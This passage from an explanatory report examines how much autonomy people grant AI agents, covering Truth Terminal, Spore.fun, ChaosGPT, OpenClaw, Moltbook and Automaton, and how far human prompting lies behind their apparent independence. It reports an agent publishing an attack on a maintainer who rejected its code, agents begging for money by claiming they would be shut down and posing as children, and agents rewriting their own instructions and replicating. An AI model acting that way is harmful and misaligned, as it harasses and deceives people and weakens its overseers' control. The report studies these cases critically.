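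The investor Marc Andreessen found the account within weeks and negotiated with it in public. The bot posted requests for $10,000 to $15,000 for technical improvements and $20,000 to $30,000 for "a little bit of financial security". In July Andreessen sent $50,000 in bitcoin, which Squiffs describes as a one-time grant. The published negotiation reads like a joke grant application, though a viral post quoted by the Daily Dot later claimed that the money was to help the bot "escape into the wild".

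The coin GOAT, short for Goatseus Maximus, a phrase from the bot's posts, launched on October 10. Lazar says a person created it, but nobody knows who. An X user asked the bot for a wallet address and sent it some tokens. People who had bought the coin then coaxed the bot into talking about GOAT, until the bot posted an official endorsement. Ayrey complained that coin promotion had come to dominate what the model was likely to write. On October 20, the bot's 1.93 million tokens passed $1 million in value. The coin's total market value later peaked at between $1 billion and $1.3 billion, depending on the source.

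Many retellings exaggerated the bot's wealth and independence. The viral post led people to think the AI was worth $150 million, which was the value of all GOAT tokens combined. The bot held about 0.2% of them, worth roughly $290,000 at that price. Academic work has also overstated the bot's independence. *Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025) states that Truth Terminal issued GOAT itself. An interview study by Hu, Rong and a third author credits the bot's fans with a launch, but still describes the bot as independently managing its X account and wallet.

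### Who approved the posts and the payments

Ayrey was open about his involvement. He told people that the bot could post anything, except that he filtered out racism and chose which messages it replied to. *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, a CIP interview in which he appears as the "human operator", explains that the model produces several possible continuations of a text, and that he selects among them and steers towards the most novel. This gives him a good deal of editorial control, even though the model writes the words. He later added a filter to reduce its replies about crypto.

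Ayrey also controlled the bot's money. Many people tried to trick the bot into sending them funds, but Lazar points out that this was useless because the bot could act only through Ayrey, who consulted it first. CoinGape's *GOAT Price At Risk?* reports that in November 2024 Ayrey moved the funds to a wallet that needs several people's signatures, and promised not to trade until he had published rules for governing it. By January 2025 the wallet held a large amount of Fartcoin, another memecoin that the bot's posts had inspired. ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal established a foundation and completed off-exchange trading of FARTCOIN* reports that Ayrey and a financial committee sold part of it privately to an anonymous buyer to avoid pushing down the market price.

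Truth Terminal therefore had very little of any of the three powers. It couldn't post or spend money without a person, who could also switch it off. It did acquire resources in one sense, since strangers sent it money because of what it wrote.

The supervision was sensible. One account got the bot to post about a token by threatening to throw it into a bathtub with a microwave, and a model so easily manipulated would not have kept a wallet for long. Pirate Wires also reports that somebody hacked Ayrey and gambled away the proceeds.

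### A legal owner for the wallet

In October 2024 Ayrey said that he planned to give Truth Terminal legal authority over its wallet. No ordinary law lets software own property, so in January 2025 he set up a foundation. It holds the bot's wallets and intellectual property, and human custodians can sign contracts on its behalf. CoinGape adds that he recruited a council of "highly ethical humans" to act as the bot's agents and advocates. ChainCatcher describes the foundation as a short-term solution and says the final goal is to make the bot an autonomous entity.

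The foundation shifts control from Ayrey to other people more than it frees the bot. If it works as he describes, he can no longer treat the money as his own, which is a real sacrifice since he could have kept it. The model can influence the people now in control only through what it writes, and they presumably decide when to take that seriously.

Lawmakers may eventually give AI agents a legal form, which might let them own their wallets without a foundation. In July 2026, Delaware's secretary of state, Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), argued in Fortune that trying to ban companies run by AI agents probably wouldn't work, and that the law should give such agents a legal form instead. Many American companies register in Delaware, so a change there would matter. Even if an agent owned its wallet, a person could still control the agent by holding the keys, editing the instructions or stopping the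 server. The earlier worry that developers might use the agent to avoid liability would also apply.

### ElizaOS and the agents that followed

One person spent months on odd experiments to create Truth Terminal. After it succeeded, an open-source toolkit called ElizaOS made it much easier for other people to launch something similar. ElizaOS supplies the memory, social media access, and wallet that a crypto agent needs. Hu and colleagues also mention Virtuals Protocol, which lets people create an agent with its own token while writing very little code.

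An ElizaOS agent can run inside a trusted execution environment, a kind of sealed hardware, but it doesn't have to. Hu and Rong say *Setting Your Pet Rock Free*, an art project by the AI group Nous Research, was the first full version of an ElizaOS agent that did. People who buy an agent's token need to know whether it runs this way, because the owner can access the agent's keys unless they are sealed in the hardware.

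Hu and colleagues call ai16z, a prominent early project, the first venture capital fund fully managed by an AI agent. Members of a blockchain organisation make recommendations to the agent. If the agent really makes the decisions, it has more autonomy than Ayrey gave his, but the members could still steer it through their advice.

By December 2024 the tokens of all such agents had a combined market value of $10 billion. That figure doesn't measure how much money people had entrusted to AI, because holders could never have sold all their tokens at the market price, as the pool example shows, and most of the tokens belonged to traders, whose purchases gave the agents no new powers. The figure also comes from the height of a boom. Roberts (2026) reports in a January newsletter that the memecoins Dogwifhat, $TRUMP and $LIBRA had lost between 91% and 99% of their value.

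### Spore.fun, where agents were supposed to create agents

Spore.fun went much further than Truth Terminal. Marvin Tong and his team at Phala Network, a company that rents out sealed computing, launched it on December 25, 2024, describing it as a "Hunger Games for AI agents". Its main rule was that only AI may create AI, and each agent had to make its own money or shut down. People could trade the agents' tokens, talk to the agents online and vote on proposals, but weren't supposed to interfere with how the agents ran.

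Each agent was an ElizaOS program in Phala's sealed hardware, and its life followed a fixed plan:

1. The new agent launches a memecoin on Pump.fun, a site for creating tokens on the Solana blockchain. It also creates login details for an X account inside the sealed hardware and starts posting.
2. It pays the rent for its server out of its token treasury.
3. If the market value of its token reaches $500,000, it may reproduce. The software copies its settings, makes random changes to things like how often it posts, and starts one or more children, each with a wallet and a token.
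4. If it misses the target within a set time, for example 14 days, it destroys itself and any money left goes into a common fund.

Under this rule, market value is the number of tokens multiplied by the latest price, so an agent with a billion tokens reaches the target at a twentieth of a cent per token. An agent can therefore reproduce without doing anything useful, as long as enough people are excited about its coin. Hu and Rong found that hype affected the early agents' prospects more than anything in their design.

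The agents also had less choice about reproducing than the description suggests, because an ordinary subroutine created the child when the price crossed the threshold. No agent had to decide to copy itself, find a server or work out how to change its own settings. The developers had given those powers to the system as a whole, mostly as fixed rules, and the language model mainly wrote the posts that might attract buyers.

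### How the family died out

Hu and Rong followed the agents between January and April 2025. They collected 17,214 posts by the original agent, all but 946 of which were replies to other accounts. They also traced the tokens on the blockchain and interviewed two of the core developers. The original agent had two children, Adam and Eve. The next three generations numbered six, four and one.

| Generation | Agents | Average children per agent |
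|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 |

A family like this can keep going only if its agents average at least one child each. Spore.fun's agents averaged well above that at first and well below it from the third generation on. By May 18, 2025, all 13 descendants of the original agent had died. The original was still running, its token had a market value of $1.1 million, and its wallet held $114,072.

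The original agent still survived, and it held far more money than most of the agents in the trials described earlier ever made. None of those agents earned enough to support itself. The original agent came closer to Level 2 of Qu and colleagues' scheme, at which an agent controls its own funds and covers its costs. But its funds depended on the price of a coin, and buyers could lose interest at any time. When the memecoin market cooled, few of its descendants could reach the target, however good their posts were.

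Speculators known as snipers made things worse by wiping out the first launches. Anyone can look at a wallet on a public blockchain, so snipers, many of them using bots, watched the wallets used to pay for new launches. They bought most of a child's tokens as soon as it appeared, while the price was lowest. Ordinary followers could then buy only at a higher price, and the child was left with little money to trade against.

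### What the human patches imply

The developers first responded by patching the launch software so that a parent spread its money over seven possible launches and kept the one with the fewest snipers. Ordinary buyers complained because the other six became worthless. In the next version, the agent created possible launches one at a time, watched who was buying, cancelled any that looked suspicious, and published the coin's address only once the buying seemed natural.

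Hu and Rong say that these patches were crucial to the survival of later generations, and ask whether the agents were evolving "in the wild" if people had to protect them. The answer depends on which claim the developers are making. They apparently didn't write the agents' posts or choose when each agent reproduced, so the rule that AI creates AI was accurate about individual births. But people wrote the first agent and the conditions for reproducing, and it was the developers rather than the agents who adapted to the snipers, by writing defences against them.

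Hu and Rong report that the developers also had a kill switch, separate from the automatic two-week rule, that let them stop any agent at will. X could stop the agents too, because it limits how much accounts post, requires a verified phone number for automated access and bans accounts that it considers inauthentic. Sealed hardware protected the agents' keys, but the developers and X could still revoke the agents' autonomy in practice.

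The most widely shared episode shows how people and agents can create a story of independence together. Two agents with identical code, Adam and Eve, replied differently on X when a developer proposed letting the community add features to their children. Adam wanted "no human-interaction features", while Eve welcomed the idea. Hu and Rong call this emergent self-determination, although they also say that the posts came from different stored conversations and not from any real intention. Tong chose to treat the posts as decisions and turned them into two sets of rules, with no protection against snipers for Adam's descendants, and spending limits and human proposals for Eve's.

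### What the holdings suggest about motives

These projects mix art, research and financial speculation, and their creators emphasise the art and research. Token holdings are useful evidence because they show who stood to gain.

| Who | What they held or received | Motive it fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Ayrey | 1.25 million GOAT, about 0.1% of the total, as gifts | Art and research, with a large windfall |
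| Truth Terminal's wallet | 1.93 million GOAT, other tokens, $50,000 in bitcoin | Depends on the people who control it |
| The ten largest GOAT holders | About 10.1% of all tokens | Speculation |
| Phala Network | Server rent from the agents' treasuries | Research, and promotion of its own product |
| Snipers | Cheap tokens from each launch | Speculation |

Ayrey says he wanted to see how ideas spread through language models and to show people how strange these models can be. Two facts support his account. He and his bot together owned only about 0.3% of GOAT, all of it given to them by other people according to Blockworks, while someone who launches a coin to get rich normally keeps a large share. He also restricted the bot's talk about crypto when that talk was making money.

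There are reasons for caution. Ayrey had hinted in August 2024 that he might do something like this, and nobody has identified the person who launched the coin. Wallets aren't labeled with their owners' names, so somebody may own more than a public list of holdings shows. Ayrey's known share was tiny, but Lazar puts it at over $800,000 in late October, and every further $100 million of market value would have added about $125,000. That much money could be hard to ignore even for someone who started the project as a joke.

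Truth Terminal's fame benefits Ayrey apart from the tokens, because it advertises Upward Spiral, the research lab he now runs. The lab plans to let customers train AI models on the values and stories they choose. Ayrey argues, and seems to believe, that many well-meaning AI systems would make the world safer than a few controlled by big companies. In the CIP interview, he sounded uneasy about other people's profits, and said many of them were making money from "what is basically — a baby."

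The motives of Spore.fun's developers are harder to judge. They had a real scientific question, because earlier simulations of digital evolution, such as Tierra and Avida, eventually stopped producing anything new, and researchers suspected that a closed environment was the cause. But every Spore.fun agent also paid Phala and demonstrated what its hardware can do. Hu and Rong don't report how many tokens the developers owned or sold, which would be the most useful evidence of whether the developers were also speculating.

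Most of the money probably went to people who had not given any agent autonomy. When GOAT's market value was $450 million, its ten largest holders had about $45 million between them, compared with less than $1.5 million for Ayrey and the bot. Other people sent tokens to the bot's wallet because a mention from the bot could make a coin famous. Blockworks calls this cheap advertising. Traders only needed somebody else to have built an agent that looked independent. Ordinary buyers who arrived late carried much of the risk. Hu and Rong ask whether anyone had properly explained that risk to them, and who is responsible when a coin launched by an agent's grandchild collapses.

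## Open-source agents left running by individuals

About 18 months before the GOAT memecoin launched, people could already run an agent on their own computers with an open-source program called Auto-GPT. The user typed in goals, and the program repeatedly called OpenAI's models to plan and carry out steps towards them. The Decoder reports that it could browse the web, save files, run code and talk to other agents. It asked for permission before each step unless the user switched on "continuous mode", which the developer called potentially dangerous, according to Gridinsoft's *Strange Enthusiasts Asked ChaosGPT to Destroy Humanity and Establish World Domination*.

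### An agent told to destroy humanity

On April 5, 2023, a YouTube channel called ChaosGPT posted a video of a modified Auto-GPT running in continuous mode. The creator had given the agent five goals, including destroying humanity, dominating the world and achieving immortality, and had told it to act as a "destructive, power-hungry, manipulative AI". The user received a warning that the agent might run forever or do things they wouldn't usually authorise. They typed "y" to accept it, according to Republic World's *What is ChaosGPT, the evil twin of AutoGPT*.

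The agent made no real progress. It searched Google for nuclear weapons, recorded what it found and tweeted about the Tsar Bomba, the most powerful nuclear bomb ever built. The video got over 119,000 views in a week, according to Know Your Meme.

The creator clearly granted this autonomy deliberately, but probably for show. Somebody who really wanted to hurt people would have little reason to film the attempt or open a YouTube channel and a Twitter account in the agent's name. Accepting the warning also carried little risk, because an agent that weak was very unlikely to do serious harm. ChaosGPT shows that somebody will remove the approvals from an agent with a destructive goal when doing so is entertaining and seems safe, but it is much weaker evidence that the same person would do so with a capable agent.

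### How OpenClaw made continuous running ordinary

OpenClaw, the software behind the OpenLife trial, brought continuously running agents to far more people. The developer Peter Steinberger made the first commit on November 25, 2025. He renamed it from Clawdbot to Moltbot on January 27, 2026, after Anthropic raised trademark concerns, and to OpenClaw three days later, according to *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026). The agent usually runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp.

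A timer called the heartbeat wakes the agent at intervals so it can check whether anything needs attention. OpenClaw's documentation gives a default interval of 30 minutes, or an hour for people who log in through Anthropic. Users can change the interval or turn the timer off.

To be useful, the agent also needs access to things like email, calendars, files and paid models. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) lists uses that range from controlling smart-home devices to trading stocks. It also notes that these agents can extend themselves by installing add-ons from a marketplace or changing their own code.

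An OpenClaw agent's instructions and personality are text files, which *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes in detail. AGENTS.md holds the operating rules, and SOUL.md holds the persona, tone and limits. The software gives the model both files on every turn, and the agent can edit them. The agent can therefore modify its instructions and its scaffold, the first two depths of self-modification, but it doesn't train its successor.

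Auto-GPT's continuous mode let an agent carry on with a task without approval, while OpenClaw's heartbeat lets an agent start work without being asked. An OpenClaw user can keep the heartbeat on and still require approval before the agent sends an email.

Running continuously has also become the default. Auto-GPT users had to turn on continuous mode, but OpenClaw's heartbeat runs unless the user turns it off. Most people who install OpenClaw presumably know that it keeps running, since Fortune and others describe it as "always on". They also have to take a deliberate step to connect an email account. Self-modification is easier to allow by accident, because the standard SOUL.md tells the agent to update the file. An owner who never opens it may not know that the agent can rewrite its own personality.

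### How many people use it

GitHub users can star a project, which is rather like bookmarking it. OpenClaw had 196,000 stars by mid-February 2026 (Willison, 2026), more than 360,000 by May, and more than 370,000 by August, so growth had slowed considerably. Downloads may have held up better. The AI Corner, a sponsored newsletter, reports 4.7 million in one week about eight months after Steinberger built the first version, though one person can download a program many times.

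Estimates of the number of actual users are rough. *Governance by Design* (2026) gives more than two million a month, based on GitHub traffic and downloads. *ASTELD* (2026) gives more than three million for April and over 500,000 running copies, which would mean about six users per copy, an odd ratio for a personal agent. *ASTELD* also gives half a million as the number of copies detectable from the internet, so its count may leave out many on home networks. Alternatively, its estimate of users may be too high.

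Nearly all of this use seems to come from individuals and small businesses. *ASTELD* found no customers among the Fortune 500. It also reports that more than 180 start-ups built around OpenClaw together earned just over $320,000 a month, an average of less than $1,800 each. None of these figures measures how many people leave the heartbeat on or let the agent act without approval.

### What Steinberger and the users wanted

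Steinberger says he built OpenClaw for convenience and fun. He wanted to talk to his agent on WhatsApp while making coffee, according to Stellar Moments' *Peter Steinberger's First Public Appearance Since Clawdbot's Viral Launch* (2026). The AI Corner reports that he built the first version in an hour because he was hungry and his coding agent had stopped working. On his blog, steipete, he calls it a "playground project" and says his goal when he began exploring AI was to have fun and inspire people.

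He is also more careful with his own agent than its reputation suggests. *OpenClaw (formerly Molt/Cloud) Overview*, a set of notes by algieg, mentions that he keeps a separate password vault for the agent so it can't use all of his logins.

*Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence about users. The researchers collected Reddit posts written between January 31 and April 26, 2026, and had a language model sort 73,093 first-person accounts by what the writer seemed to value. Autonomy was the most common value, at 19.9% of posts, followed by dependability at 19.8% and affordability at 14.0%. In this study, autonomy is about the user's own goals rather than the agent's freedom from control, so the figure doesn't measure how many posts asked for an unsupervised agent.

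Ma and colleagues read some of the posts closely and found that users who valued autonomy mostly gained time rather than better work. These users also kept giving the agent more access. One user was arranging a phone number for it and "access to a debit card with access to capital". The researchers read only 40 excerpts from this group, so they can't say how common such plans are.

Other users set limits before they started. One ran the agent on a rented server to keep it away from personal files. Another limited their involvement to one rule, that "nothing sends without a human". But users disliked answering permission requests in the middle of a task, and one asked how to stop the agent from asking about things they had already told it to do.

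The heartbeat also cost some people money they hadn't meant to spend. One user discovered that they were paying for 48 heartbeats a day, one every 30 minutes by default, just to check whether anything was scheduled. At four cents each, as in the earlier OpenLife example, this would cost about $58 a month. The user had installed the agent deliberately but probably hadn't chosen to pay for it to wake up that often.

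| What the post was mainly about | Share in which the user got what they valued |
|---|---|
| Time saved or lost | 76.1% |
| Whether the agent did the task well | 67.7% |
| Money and other resources used | 34.7% |
| The work of supervising the agent | 29.4% |
| Exposure to risk | 10.7% |

The posts about risk mostly described access that users had granted, not harm they had suffered. So people can be uneasy about an agent's access and still leave it in place because the agent saves them time. People who post on Reddit may be unusually keen on agents or unusually annoyed by them, though, and one person may have written many of the posts. The researchers also tested the model's sorting on the same 400 posts they had used to develop the categories, which may make the sorting look more accurate than it is.

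Individuals also emphasise convenience. The blogger krausefx wants to keep coding agents supplied with tasks while away from the desk, to get the most out of model use already paid for. OpenClaw's website quotes people who use it for expense reports, preparing for performance reviews and catching up on meetings they skipped. The project chose these quotations, so they are advertising, but the uses are plausibly ordinary.

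Other studies are less informative about why people give agents autonomy. *Examining Users' Behavioural Intention to Use OpenClaw Through the Cognition--Affect--Conation Framework* (2026) found that people had a better attitude towards the agent when they thought it was personalised, intelligent and useful. The same would be true of most software. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), students used OpenClaw for about 45 minutes with fake documents and a test email account. The researchers chose what the agent could reach, so the study can't show how much access the students would have given it to their own files.

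### The agent that attacked a maintainer

In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a minor speed improvement to matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. The maintainers had marked the task as suitable for beginners. One of them, Scott Shambaugh, rejected the change. The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written accusing him of prejudice, as Willison describes.

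Shambaugh later analysed the account's activity and reported in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the agent had been active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours. It published the 1,100-word attack eight hours into that period. This is good evidence that software was running the account, but it doesn't show who decided on the attack, because a person could have sent the agent an instruction at any time.

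The agent's operator came forward anonymously about six days after the attack. In a statement that The Shamblog quotes, they called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. They had told it to find and fix bugs, submit the fixes, and schedule almost all of its own work. They also had it write a public blog so they could read about its progress instead of receiving messages.

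The operator said they usually sent replies of five to ten words. When the agent told them about a comment on its code, they typically answered, "you respond, dont ask me". They said they hadn't ordered the attack or read it before it appeared. After the criticism began, they said, they told the agent only to "act more professional".

If the statement is true, the operator deliberately let the agent run without approval, since it kept bringing things to them and they told it not to. The operator also took precautions, mainly to protect themselves. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, which kept the operator's personal data safe but did not protect the people the agent might write about. The operator also switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing. In terms of the earlier decision rule, the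 operator could expect to bear only a small share of any harm because they stayed anonymous.

The agent's SOUL.md file described it as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to champion free speech and not to stand down when it was right. Shambaugh points out that the file contained none of the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's safeguards. It also contained no instruction to hurt anyone, whereas ChaosGPT's creator had asked for destruction.

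It isn't clear who wrote the lines about standing down and free speech. The operator said they didn't know when these had been added or changed. The agent could have written them, since the file contained an invitation to edit it. The agent may also have picked up ideas on Moltbook, a social network for agents where it had spent some time. But the free-speech line misspells "amendment", which suggests a human author, and the operator has a motive to play down their own part. The file also contained an instruction to tell the user about any changes, so if the agent followed it, the operator should have known.

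Shambaugh gives three explanations and his own odds for each:

- The agent wrote and published the attack without direction (75%). This covers both a personality file that the operator made combative and one that became so through the agent's edits, and he suspects a mixture.
- The operator ordered the attack, or saw it coming and approved it (20%).
- A human wrote it while pretending to be an agent, or prompted a chatbot by hand (5%).

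These odds are the judgment of one informed person, who was also the victim. Nobody has publicly verified the operator's identity or published the agent's full logs, its messages with the operator or the earlier versions of SOUL.md. A copy of the file on the agent's blog matches the operator's version except for some missing lines at the end, but this is weak corroboration because the operator could also post to that blog.

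The operator could have stopped the agent at any time but kept it running for six days after the attack, and didn't explain why. Shambaugh thinks they were too interested in seeing how the experiment would turn out. He asked the operator to shut the agent down, and its GitHub account then became inactive.

### How human prompting can pass for independence

Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook on January 28, 2026, as a forum where only AI agents could post. More than 150,000 agents registered within three days. Some seemed to found a religion called Crustafarianism, and others wrote manifestos declaring humanity obsolete. Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity".

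People had far more influence over these posts than it seemed. *When Agents Talk* (2026) explains that owners write files setting out an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules, which makes the agent more like a programmable persona than an independent actor. In an experiment reported in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), researchers woke their agents every 20 minutes to follow the same seven steps, starting with checking notifications and replying to comments. Someone who saw only the posts could have thought the agents were choosing to socialise.

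An owner could also tell an agent to post something immediately. The news site 404 Media discovered that Moltbook's security was so poor that outsiders could post as somebody else's agent. The security company Wiz found that about 17,000 human accounts were behind the 1.5 million agents that Moltbook claimed, or roughly 88 agents per account. Far fewer people had therefore given an agent any autonomy than the number of agents suggests.

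Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to estimate how much of the behaviour was independent. An agent that posts only when its heartbeat wakes it should do so at regular intervals, while a person's prompts arrive at odd times. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts divided by their average length:

$$\text{CoV} = \frac{\sigma}{\mu}$$

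For example, an agent that posts exactly every four hours has a CoV of 0. If the gaps are instead 30 minutes, 30 minutes, 14 hours and one hour, the average is still four hours but the standard deviation is about 5.8 hours, so the CoV is about 1.4. Li classified accounts with a CoV below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as human-influenced.

| Li's category | Share of accounts with at least five posts |
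|---|---|
| Autonomous | 15.3% |
| Unclear | 29.9% |
| Human-influenced | 54.8% |

These percentages cover only 9,838 of the 55,932 agents in the data, because the others had posted too little to classify. Shambaugh cites the study as evidence that humans posing as bots produced about 54% of Moltbook's activity, but Li counted accounts, not activity. Human influence can also mean only that a person prompted a real agent.

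*Autoreflection* (2026) objects that irregular timing doesn't prove human involvement. An agent may post at odd times because somebody mentioned it, its owner closed the laptop or the money for model calls ran out. It may also wake on schedule and decide not to post. The paper describes three early agents whose records show patterns that, it argues, no human could plausibly have kept up. The researchers who woke their agents every 20 minutes also had to restart some sessions by hand, sometimes at a different frequency, so even agents following a fixed script can have irregular gaps.

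Li's method can also overstate autonomy. If an owner writes a promotional message and has an agent post versions of it every four hours, those posts would count as autonomous even though the owner supplied the ideas, because the method estimates only whether a person triggered each post.

Li tested this theory using a 44-hour shutdown of Moltbook, after which owners had to log their agents in again. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after it reopened, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. This fits the theory, but it is more direct evidence that these accounts had attentive owners, who may prompt their agents more often or may just have noticed the shutdown sooner. Two other possible signs of human influence, the wording of the posts and the owners' Twitter profiles, had no significant relationship with timing. Li takes this to mean that they measure different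 things, but it also means they don't support the classification.

The evidence about the most famous episodes is stronger because it doesn't depend only on timing. Li examined six viral phenomena and found that none clearly began with an autonomous agent. Separately, Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute traced several popular screenshots to human marketing accounts or to posts that never existed. The behaviour that looked most independent was therefore often the least reliable evidence that agents were acting on their own. Li also found that four closely coordinated accounts produced 32% of all comments.

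Some people may also have left their agents running and forgotten about them. Three-quarters of the agents that Li first classified as autonomous later disappeared from the data. One likely reason is that their owners had to log them in again after the shutdown but didn't notice or no longer cared.

### Attention sought and attention that followed

Most of these projects became famous, but that doesn't show that their creators wanted fame. Their actions before they had an audience are better evidence of their motives.

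| Person | Best-supported motive | Did they seek attention? |
|---|---|---|
| ChaosGPT's creator | Entertainment or fame | Yes: the video and Twitter account were part of the project |
| Steinberger | Convenience and fun | Partly: he shared the code and hoped to inspire people |
| OpenClaw users on Reddit | Convenience | Mostly no: they describe work done for themselves |
| MJ Rathbun's operator | Experiment, by their own account | Unclear: the agent blogged publicly, but the operator stayed anonymous |
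| People behind fake or promotional Moltbook posts | Promotion | Yes |

Steinberger benefited greatly from the attention without selling a token. By mid-February, less than three months after the first commit, he had announced that he was joining OpenAI and that OpenClaw would move to a foundation. People were also asking how they could invest. But there is little sign that he planned this. He told The Pragmatic Engineer that the project was "one dude [me] sitting at home having fun". He had already sold his previous software company, according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for OpenClaw* (2026), so he probably had less need than most people to make money from it.

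The operator of MJ Rathbun is harder to judge. Shambaugh thinks the operator may have staged the agent's independence out of curiosity or ideology, for attention, or to troll people. But the operator had little reason to expect a dispute over a small code change to go viral, and an anonymous person can't gain much fame. Somebody launched a RATHBUN memecoin within two hours of the story spreading, but Shambaugh thinks opportunistic strangers were probably responsible.

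Even if the operator never sought attention and started the agent out of curiosity, they may have kept it running autonomously because so many people were watching.

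## Agents told to earn their own running costs

An OpenClaw agent costs its owner money even when it finds nothing to do. In 2026 some developers announced agents that would pay their own running costs and shut down if they couldn't. Such an agent needs permission to hold and spend money, and it has to earn at least as much as it costs to run.

### What an agent has to earn

Qu and colleagues express this as a break-even condition, which in simpler notation is:

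$$\mathbb{E}[R] \geq M + T + S + F + W$$

The left side, $\mathbb{E}[R]$, is the agent's expected revenue over some period, such as a week. The right side contains its costs over the same period: model calls ($M$), outside tools ($T$), rented servers and storage ($S$), transaction fees ($F$), and money wasted on failed attempts ($W$).

Failed attempts can easily be the largest cost. Qu and colleagues cite the Remote Labor Index, a 2025 test in which a leading agent succeeded at only 2.5% of freelance projects. Suppose each project pays $100 and each attempt costs $5. At that success rate, the agent needs 40 attempts on average to get paid once, so it spends $200 to earn $100. If it succeeded 10% of the time, it would spend only $50 to earn the same amount. (The $100 and $5 are invented, and newer agents may well succeed more often.)

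An agent blogging as samiopenlife reports, in *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned*, a budget of $30 a day and a single payment of $50 for building a client's bot. It therefore earned about 63 cents a day, or 2% of its costs. To break even, it would have needed a contract like that every 40 hours. Spending less wouldn't have been enough, because even waking once an hour, at the four cents per waking assumed earlier, would have cost 96 cents a day.

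These figures aren't very reliable. The $2,370 is exactly $30 times 79, so it looks like a budget rather than a record of spending. The blog also seems to belong to sami, the OpenLife agent, but the researchers who ran that trial reported an allowance of $15 a day and counted a $5 book sale as the first money any agent earned on its own. A person may have helped with the $50 contract, or the blog may be wrong.

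Other people and agents have reported very different results. Olivia (2026), in *I am an autonomous AI agent. 10 weeks, 2 sales, $54*, describes an agent that sold two packs of settings for a coding tool at $27 each. Qu and colleagues cite a LinkedIn post about an agent that published over 2,000 blog posts. SOURCE // LABS's *96 Hours of Autonomous Bounty Hunting* makes the largest claim, about an agent that looked on GitHub for bugs it could be paid to fix.

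| Agent | Period | Reported income | Income per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| samiopenlife | 79 days | $50 | $0.63 |
| Olivia | 10 weeks | $54 | $0.77 |
| The agent that wrote blog posts | 1 week | About $200 | About $29 |
| SOURCE // LABS's agent | 4 days | $800 | $200 |

The highest daily incomes come from the shortest periods, as one would expect if people mostly write about an agent when it has had a good week. All four figures are unverified claims by the agents or their owners.

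If the $800 is real, that agent easily broke even. Qu and colleagues mention a model that costs roughly a dollar an hour to run, so 96 hours might cost about $96. But the agent relied on a human's identity, because it worked through its owner's GitHub account. Qu and colleagues argue that being profitable at one narrow job, or only occasionally, may be enough. This is reasonable, but an agent with irregular income also needs savings to last until the next payment.

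An agent can meet the break-even condition with income obtained by any means. Tangermann (2026), in *AI Has Learned to Panhandle*, reports that people were receiving messages from agents that begged for $20 and claimed they would be shut down without it. Some of the agents pretended to be children. Qu and colleagues had warned that an agent pursuing steady revenue might turn to spam or fraud because these pay better, even if its developer never intended it. Telling an agent to earn money or stop running makes this more likely.

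### Automaton and the company that sells it servers

The best-known attempt is Automaton, open-source software that Sigil Wen released in February 2026 through his company, Conway Research. Wen claimed to have built the first AI that earns its own existence, improves itself and replicates without a human. He thinks AI is already capable enough to act independently and is held back mainly by a lack of permission. ChainCatcher quotes his complaint that OpenClaw can't buy servers, register domain names or pay for computing on its own, because the internet is designed for human users.

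Conway Research's *Automaton*, the project's own description, explains how an agent is meant to live:

1. A person installs the software and gives the agent a name, a first instruction and the person's own crypto address. The software creates a wallet for the agent.
2. The agent works in a continuous loop. It can rent servers, pay for model calls and register domains, using stablecoins, which are crypto tokens designed to hold a steady value.
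3. While running, it can edit its own source code, install tools, change how often it wakes and rewrite a file describing who it is.
4. If it does well, it can rent another server, put money in a new wallet, write an instruction for a "child" agent and start it.
5. As its balance falls, it switches to a cheaper model and wakes less often. At zero it stops.

Self-modification here covers changing instructions and scaffold code, but not training a successor. A child is another copy of the software with its own instructions and money. TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026) adds that the agent can upgrade its own model, which presumably means switching to a newer one that someone else trained.

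The agent also has three laws it can't edit. The first two are never to harm anyone, even if obeying means running out of money, and to earn its living through honest work. The laws are in a protected file, which prevents the agent from rewriting them but doesn't make the model obey them. The pressure to break them is greatest when the agent has almost run out of money, which is also when it is instructed to seek "any path to revenue".

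The creator keeps more control than the slogan "No human operator required" suggests. The software logs every change the agent makes to itself, and the creator has full rights to inspect these changes. Automaton also has a command for adding money to an agent, so people can subsidise one indefinitely. An agent that is still running after several months therefore hasn't necessarily earned anything.

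Conway Research has a direct commercial interest in the idea, though Wen may also sincerely believe that AI should be able to act without permission. Its Conway Cloud rents servers and model access to agents without requiring a human account, and Wen wrote in the project's description that he had bought more servers to expand it. The description says of the rule that an agent must pay or stop, "This is not a punishment. It is physics," but any hosting company treats an unpaid bill the same way. The company gets paid whether the money comes from an agent's customers or its creator, and each child agent is another customer. Phala, which rented servers to the Spore.fun agents, was in a similar position.

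### Buterin's objection

Vitalik Buterin, the Ethereum co-founder, objected publicly within days. Cryptoast's *Un agent IA autonome qui « finance sa propre existence » avec x402 ?*, a French news article, reports two parts of his argument:

- Longer gaps between what an AI does and when humans can respond are bad for the world. Ethereum's purpose is to free people, and he sees no gain in creating something else that freely does what it likes while people's own situation stays the same or gets worse.
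- The agents aren't really sovereign, because they depend on models run by highly centralised companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

If the second point is right, the first is less urgent, because a model company that cuts off an agent can stop it or force it onto another model. The agents also depend on a single host, Conway Cloud, which could disable them no matter how much money they had. But model companies would first have to notice a harmful agent, and Buterin worries that nobody may be watching.

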